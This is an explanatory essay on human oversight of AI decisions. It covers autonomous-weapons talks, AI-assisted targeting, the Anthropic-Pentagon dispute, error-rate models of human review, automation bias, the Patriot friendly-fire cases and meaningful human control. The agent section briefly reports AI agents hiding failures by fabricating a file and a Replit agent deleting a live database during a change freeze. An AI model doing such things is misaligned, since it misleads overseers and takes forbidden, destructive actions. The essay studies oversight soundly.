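Existing law forbids an officer to attack civilians with any weapon, but the exchange about "provided they determine" shows that governments read it differently. Norway thinks it may require the officer to reassess the attack at nine o'clock, whereas Israel doesn't think it requires a human determination for each use. If each state decides for itself what the law requires, both can claim to comply. Austria made this point when it called for legal clarity and warned against "a myriad of national approaches".

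The Red Cross calls for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. During the September talks it also asked states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house, by contrast, can become a military target because soldiers are using it and stop being one when they leave. A weapon that recognises only the house might not detect the change.

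Supporters of a treaty also argue that the weapons are already in use and that more talks will delay the rules. In November, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that the September report already contained enough to negotiate a treaty in one year.

These states have a large majority in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution there calling for negotiations on an instrument, which is more states than the convention has members. But a government that supports negotiations may not accept a particular ban. Stop Killer Robots counted a little over 95 states that supported a treaty at the November conference.

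The General Assembly decides by vote, so it could start negotiations that no single country could block. States have also made treaties outside the UN, such as those on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that In den Bosch warned of a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons if the Geneva talks failed. Such a treaty could have stronger rules, but it wouldn't bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they joined.

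### The Pentagon's own rule

American forces have had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

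The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The United States said in Geneva in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the appropriate level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. An officer might exercise enough judgement by deciding where and when to launch, provided the weapon behaves as expected.

The stricter part requires senior officials to review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them. They check, for example, that testing has shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks.

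Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the government hadn't published a new version by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble safeguards that American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva. Until the new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon plans to drop those provisions too.

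### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made a clearer commitment about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check whether either country complies.

It also doesn't cover the steps that lead up to the decision. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles will depend heavily on the system that produced the warning. If an AI system has misread the data, the president still makes the final decision but may base it on an attack that isn't happening. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

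The three largest nuclear powers are all upgrading their arsenals, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). More recently, the United States said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings at the 2026 Asia-Pacific summit, but it didn't support a binding treaty.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". This put him in conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop either exclusion.

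On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist yet. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

Amodei's stated objection here is about competence, so it would no longer apply if tests showed that a later model could tell soldiers from civilians well enough and the safeguards existed. He didn't argue, as Heyns did, that a machine should never take a life however accurate it was. But his objection to mass surveillance concerned people's rights, and a more reliable model might make that surveillance worse.

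The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. This objection is about which people should decide, rather than whether people or machines should. It has some force, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. But it doesn't follow that a company must sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, especially when the customer can buy from someone else.

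On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under OpenAI's published wording, the Pentagon may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends on those rules, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

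Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The litigation continued into late August. Those early rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and didn't settle whether a machine may select and attack targets.

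### When the machine chooses and the person approves

Suppose an AI system searches drone video, phone records and satellite pictures, and gives an officer a list of fifty buildings to bomb. She approves all fifty, and pilots carry out the attacks. Neither the Geneva definition nor Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons covers the system, because it is decision support. But if the officer has no time to check the list, the system has in effect chosen the targets.

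In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system used in Gaza that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was often whether the target was a man. The officers believed the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. This check would catch few of those mistakes, because a civilian mistaken for a militant would usually also be a man.

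The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources rather than a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ over how much the officers really decided, and a rule that merely requires a person to approve every target wouldn't settle how much that person decides.

The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The war began the day after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and the agencies were still phasing them out. Anthropic's ban on using its products in fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented this use if people approved the strikes. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal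 Gap* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said humans make the final decision.

A total of a thousand targets in a day doesn't show whether the approvals were careful, because the time available for each depends on how many officers shared the work. One officer working around the clock would have had an average of 86 seconds per target and could hardly have examined any of them, whereas fifty would each have had more than an hour per target.

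In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan worries that faster targeting makes human judgement procedural rather than reflective. She says concern about AI targeting was largely theoretical until an American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, most of them students. The deaths don't by themselves show what part AI played in choosing the target, or whether a slower review would have caught the mistake.

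Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) proposes rules that would also apply to decision-support systems. Armed forces would have to keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle, and ensure that life-and-death decisions aren't automated in practice. The provision on human review of targets identified by AI, which states removed in September, would have addressed part of the problem, though a review could still last only 20 seconds.

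To establish whether the officers in Iran had really made the decisions, an investigator would need to know how many of them reviewed targets, how long they spent on each, what they saw besides the system's recommendation, and how often they rejected it. The Diplomatic Insight says the classified contracts for such systems do not require disclosure of information or an independent audit.

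## Does putting a human in the loop improve decisions?

An officer who reviews the targets a system suggests improves the list only if she removes more mistakes than she adds. Rejecting many targets doesn't necessarily improve it, because some of those she rejects may be lawful. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers are enough to calculate her net effect.

Suppose a bank's AI system approves or refuses loans, and a clerk reviews each decision before it takes effect. The system errs at rate *e*. The clerk corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

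final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the system gets 5 percent of applications wrong (*e*), and the clerk corrects 40 percent of those mistakes (*c*) but overturns 3 percent of the correct decisions (*f*). Out of 1,000 applications, the system gets 50 wrong and the clerk corrects 20 of them, leaving 30. She also overturns an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct decisions, which brings the total to 58.5 mistakes. Her review therefore raises the error rate from 5 percent to 5.85 percent.

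With the same *e* and *c*, her review helps only if *f* is below about 2.1 percent. More than half of her reversals have to be right, and here only 20 out of 48.5 are. The limit on *f* falls as the system improves. She could overturn up to 10 percent of the system's correct answers without doing net harm if it erred 20 percent of the time, but only about 0.4 percent if it erred 1 percent of the time.

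The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes are often much worse than others. If the system's typical mistake is to mark a civilian's house for bombing, and the officer's typical mistake is to spare a lawful target, keeping her in the loop may be worthwhile even if she adds more mistakes than she removes.

A skilled reviewer can also make decisions worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychological research, describes a hypothetical hospital where the AI diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and the doctors 80 percent. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree about 26 patients in every hundred, and the AI will be right about 18 of them. A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would raise the error rate from 10 to 20 percent. To improve on the AI, she has to recognise the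 eight cases where she is right.

### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

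Hedges' *g* measures each difference by dividing the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. In those experiments, letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better on average.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments shows this contrast clearly because the AI was equally accurate in both of the tasks tested.

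| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the human-AI team cut the error rate from the AI's 27 percent to 10 percent. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes there, and changed at least 5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones in the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits the figures but is a guess.

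The comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because researchers learn which party was better only after the experiment, whereas a hospital or a bank has to choose in advance. Taking the higher of two uncertain scores also tends to exaggerate how good the winner was.

Newer systems haven't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap too much to tell whether it is.

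Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Many of the tasks involved writing or designing something, so the newer analysis provides less direct evidence about review than the older one.

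### Which mistakes reviewers catch

The values of *c* and *f* depend heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

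Reviewers caught 82 percent of garbled numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules about what counted as an emission. Only 21 percent of reviewers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. So the reviewers were best at catching slips that a simple program might also find, and worst where the job needed expertise.

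A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because the task was too hard. Half the reviewers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the rest. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning that effort discourages correction. But this group was slightly more accurate, at 68 percent against 66 percent, because it also rejected fewer correct figures. The gain in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between reviewers.

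People who disliked AI and automation were more accurate than those who liked them, because they let fewer errors through. This doesn't show that sceptics make the best reviewers in general, since more than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favoured suspicion. A reviewer who correctly judges two thirds of right answers and two thirds of wrong answers would cut the error rate here from 57 percent to 33 percent. With a system that errs only 5 percent of the time, she would raise the error rate to 33 percent. She would probably overturn fewer answers if she knew the system was reliable, but then she might also miss more of its mistakes.

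### Reviewers with biases of their own

Institutions often want a human reviewer to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, tested whether one does. The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed.

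Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from one that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who were given the discriminatory AI followed it as often as those given the fair one. Neither AI influenced individual choices much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But this was enough to shift the overall pattern. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that tendency disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI didn't remove the bias towards Germans.

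Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much of its advice, but they were no more likely to ignore bad advice than good, so their independence didn't make them an effective safeguard.

However, the discriminatory AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, at least on the researchers' small dataset. The professionals earned money by choosing good performers, so following it wasn't a mistake by the measure that determined their pay. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank that wants its clerks to stop discrimination has to tell them to treat it as an error even when it is profitable.

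### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Many American judges see a risk score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, and the review found no sign of over-reliance. In one of the studies, the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. This evidence from real decisions suggests that automation bias is not the main problem.

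The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American and most of them simple statistical formulas. A judge who ignores a score calculated from nine facts about a defendant might respond differently to a chatbot that gives reasons for its recommendation.

The strongest study is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. At a first hearing, the judge either releases the defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. Researchers can't observe what someone who had to pay bail would have done without it. But the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases, so the researchers could still work out whether it changed the judge's error rate.

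Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not detectably improve decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 75 percent when the judge had. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because too many people who would have caused no trouble would have had to post cash bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though it dates from 2024 or earlier. In this court, then, it made sense to keep a human decision maker and to disregard the algorithm's recommendation fairly often.

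NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study that found the reverse in another American city, using bail decisions made between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm for 12 percent of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54 percent of the high-risk defendants it would have detained. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have if it had released the same number of people. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

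Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the simple yes-or-no model, random overriding means that *c* equals *f*. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong answers at the same rate will harm any system that is right more than half the time.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but they reported considering useful facts that the score left out, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by things unrelated to the case. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people for some time.

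Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed algorithmic recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* suggests that recommendations influence judges more than the review implies. Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, this happened even though the predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't responding to new information about the defendant. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, for instance, the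 judge can point out that the algorithm recommended the release.

The court studies are good evidence against the idea that reviewers always rubber-stamp. They are no evidence that frequent overriding means careful review.

### Why watching a machine is hard

Automation bias lowers *c* in two ways. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because the machine gave it, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Even diligent reviewers can make these mistakes, because after a system has been right 500 times in a row, checking the next answer closely seems like a waste of time and usually is one.

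In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave a person to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. People are poor at watching for rare events, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the more the system does, the more the operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in. If the bank clerk once assessed thirty loans a day from scratch and now approves three hundred, she gets little practice at the judgement she is supposed to supply, and her successor may never learn it.

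### The Patriot missiles of 2003

The American Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, had all these problems at once. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

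Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from an earlier system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But during the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for step-by-step control, and the Army became very confident in it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

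In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Commanders wanted a second look before the next shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which meant nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Later, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer serving as tactical director ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck an American F-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

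The standby rule had formally put a human back in the loop, since the system couldn't fire until a person acted. But the director either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would launch a missile, so he never made the decision that the rule was supposed to give him.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Army's procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced only nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked very badly, and a battery often had poor links to other radars. A crew with little information beyond the computer's false track has no good reason to overrule the computer.

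The crew also had little time. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of one type of Iraqi missile at three to four minutes and of another at six to seven, and the crew would have only part of that. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that some of the skills operators needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied" because of twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles. After the war, the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

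Patriot's error rate looks excellent when measured per flight but alarming when measured per engagement. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But those two were among only eleven engagements, an 18 percent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Crews mostly saw evidence of the low rate, because nearly every aircraft passed safely and gave them another reason to trust the system.

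Patriot had engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and it probably stopped every one. But after the F-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot fire only with its specific permission, which Hawley says would often have come too late against a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how many people the delay might have killed. The MIT slides estimate that failing to fire could kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. By those estimates, a reviewer who prevented several mistaken shots but delayed one necessary shot could do far more harm than good.

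### Who gets the blame

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

The director is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. This is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone is blamed, though unfairly.

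Fear of blame can also distort the review. If a clerk will get in trouble for a bad loan she approved against the system's advice, but not for one it recommended, she has a reason to agree with the system even when she thinks it is wrong. Her employer also has less reason to fix the system if its failures go on her record.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises companies and officials who use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without showing that the human has any effect. It cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. The reassurance seems to work, as In-Mind reports a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a person was involved. It notes that even a purely symbolic role can make the process feel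 more familiar. Adding a reviewer may therefore increase trust in a system without making it more accurate.

### Agents that act faster than people can check

A loan system produces one answer per application, whereas an AI agent carries out a long task through many actions of its own, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that agents therefore make the old problems of oversight much worse.

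The first difficulty is the number of actions to check. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes. If she checks a random tenth, she can prevent only about a tenth of the errors she would have caught by checking them all. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, but users who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

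The risk of error also grows with the number of steps. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in a hundred steps, if the mistakes are independent. A reviewer who checked every step, caught 40 percent of the mistakes and never raised a false alarm would still leave a 45 percent chance that at least one mistake got through.

People who review an agent's work often take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often reasonable, but agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't find. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account of its work may then have no way to notice the problem.

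Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training could, over time, produce agents that sound more confident and are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility but don't measure it. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on failing attention comes from users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that reviewers struggle than of how much worse they get over time.

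A person has little need to follow an AI agent's every step if a program can check the finished work, as it can with a formal proof. But that check is little help when a step along the way causes the harm, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database.

### When review helps

Human review works best when the reviewer has skill or information that the AI lacks. The people who identified birds were better at it than the AI, and the best bail judges used facts that the score left out. A doctor who can examine the patient has a similar advantage over a system that has only the scan. If she too has only the scan and reads it less accurately than the system, she has no obvious way to tell which of the system's answers to reject.

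She also needs time to use what she knows, practice in using it well, and an accurate idea of what her approval will set in motion. The Patriot director lacked the last of these, which made the standby rule useless. An approval rate doesn't measure any of these things. A clerk who overturns 5 percent of decisions might be catching every error or interfering at random, and the bank can't tell which until it checks how many of those reversals were right.

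The case for human review is stronger where a wrong action is irreversible and a wrong refusal does little harm. A second opinion before an amputation, for example, usually means only some delay. The case is weaker where hesitation is dangerous, as with an incoming missile.

When an AI is clearly better than a person at a decision and both have the same information, asking the person to judge every case again will probably add mistakes. The person may contribute more by doing a different part of the work. For example, a loan clerk could call applicants whose documents seem inconsistent and give the system what she learns, instead of guessing which of its decisions to reverse.

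Someone who thinks a person should decide about loans, even if the machine does it better, can accept the extra mistakes, which in the first example are 8.5 more wrong decisions per thousand applications. But the person has authority only if the clerk is really deciding. If the clerk approves everything the machine decides, the error rate stays at 5 percent and the machine is still making the decisions.

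## How can the line between human and machine decisions be drawn in practice?

To draw an effective line, lawmakers and designers have to decide both which decisions need a person and what that person must be able to do. Otherwise, a loan clerk who approves everything the machine decides still satisfies a rule that a person must approve every loan. Lawmakers and designers have mostly sorted decisions by subject, by what is at stake, by whether anyone can check the result, or by outcome, letting the machine approve but not refuse.

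### By subject

Since 1978, French data protection law has forbidden courts from using automated profiling of someone's personality as the basis for a ruling that assesses their behaviour. Better software doesn't weaken a rule like this, so it suits people who believe humans should have the authority to make certain decisions even if machines would make them better.

Rules that ban AI from a subject such as sentencing fail because other people prepare much of a judge's decision. She may choose the sentence herself but rely on a probation report whose author started from a risk score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consider a risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Nobody can check that from outside, and the judge may not know how much the score influenced her. Rules defined by subject also miss related decisions.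 A ban on AI in sentencing does not cover parole, where officials also decide how long someone spends in prison.

### By stakes

The European Union's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. In *AllotNet*, a paper about software for allocating humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) notes that the Act's entry on public assistance covers only public authorities and those acting for them. A charity that runs the same program on its own caseload may escape these duties, even though wrongly excluding a family does the same harm.

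Small stakes can also add up. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. Few of the replies matter on their own, but a series of slightly careless ones could reveal an unpublished result.

Designers can more easily judge whether an act can be undone, so they can require human approval before an agent deletes, pays or publishes anything. But an agent can ignore this requirement if it exists only as an instruction. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent couldn't have done this if the system had blocked it from deleting data.

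### By whether anyone can check the result

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted filing against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The check has to use a source outside the filing because an invented case looks just like a real one on the page. Robbins similarly proposes confining machines to descriptive outputs.

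People often skip the outside check. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The quotation came to light only after a university researcher alerted the press. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist.

A result can also pass a check that tests the wrong thing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would never have exposed the fault. Similarly, the cases cited in a lawyer's filing may all exist and still not support her argument.

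If lawmakers drew the line by whether an answer can be checked, machines would take over much of mathematics and bookkeeping, and people would keep tasks like choosing posters. People would keep those tasks because nobody can check the answers, which doesn't show that people choose well.

### By direction

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse or delay treatment as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed clinician may do that, though AI may still approve claims. The reasoning is that a mistaken refusal may harm the patient's health, while the insurer loses money on a mistaken approval.

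Nowak applies the same principle to humanitarian aid. AllotNet, which he published in November 2026, scores households by the strength of their moral claim, proposes a package of help for some of them and queues these proposals for human review. It is not allowed to reject anyone on its own. Nowak points to scandals such as Robodebt, in which the Australian government sent hundreds of thousands of people automated and often false demands to repay benefits.

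He demonstrated the planner on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million. It proposed packages for 109,650 of them. Of the 1,000 households with the strongest claims by the system's own scoring, 616 got nothing.

This happens because the planner favours packages that remove the most need per dollar, and large families cost more to help. Among the 1,000 top-ranked households, those left out were slightly needier than those served, but their basic monthly needs cost a median of $163, compared with $105. One household ranked 281st and lacked 97 percent of what it needed, yet received nothing, while another ranked 221,544th and lacked under 6 percent, but got a $40 package because a small sum was enough to close its gap.

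The program rejected nobody, but when the budget is fixed, whoever orders the queue decides who goes without. A reviewer who saw only the proposed packages would never see the 616 households. An aid agency could fix the rule by counting any household still unserved at the end of a round as refused, so that a person would have to review it. Spending ten minutes on each of the 290,350 unserved households would take about 48,000 hours, so the agency could start with the 616, which would take about 103 hours.

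### Tracking and tracing

Assigning a decision to a person doesn't guarantee that she controls what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people actually control a system and not only formally. They adapted the conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors while a stranger needs help outside may see the reason to go out but be unable to act on it.

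The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The *tracing* condition requires its actions to lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it.

A tester can check whether a system tracks facts and reasons by asking what it would do if they were different. A weapon system, for example, should report children at a target when they are there and not otherwise. The tester can also change something irrelevant, such as adding snow to the background of a husky photo shown to the wolf program, and see whether the answer changes.

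AllotNet does badly on a test like this. If two more children join a household and each person's need stays equally deep, many relief workers would see a stronger reason to help. But the moral score doesn't include the number of people a package helps, and the larger family costs more, so it would tend to move down the queue.

The test depends on which reasons count and whose they are. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, gives the example of a car that should change lanes in a way the driver finds smooth, because the driver wants that. But the car must also obey traffic law, whatever the driver wants.

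Sometimes all the relevant reasons together don't settle a choice, as in Tasioulas's example of choosing a career. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is a problem for tracking. The festival's reasons may not settle the choice between two good posters. A system that responded perfectly to those reasons could then choose either poster, so it would do better to show the director both.

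An examiner could test tracing differently, by asking the responsible person to predict what the system will do in a set of cases, including some where it fails, and then asking what she would have to answer for. The same person has to pass both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one in that case both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

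The person overseeing a system also needs the power to act. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Her own sense of control is not enough to show that they match, so *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measures both what drivers of partly automated cars do and how much control they feel they have.

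Kozlovski discusses a manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert can't know this. His signature is on the decision, but he can't explain it and would fail the prediction test.

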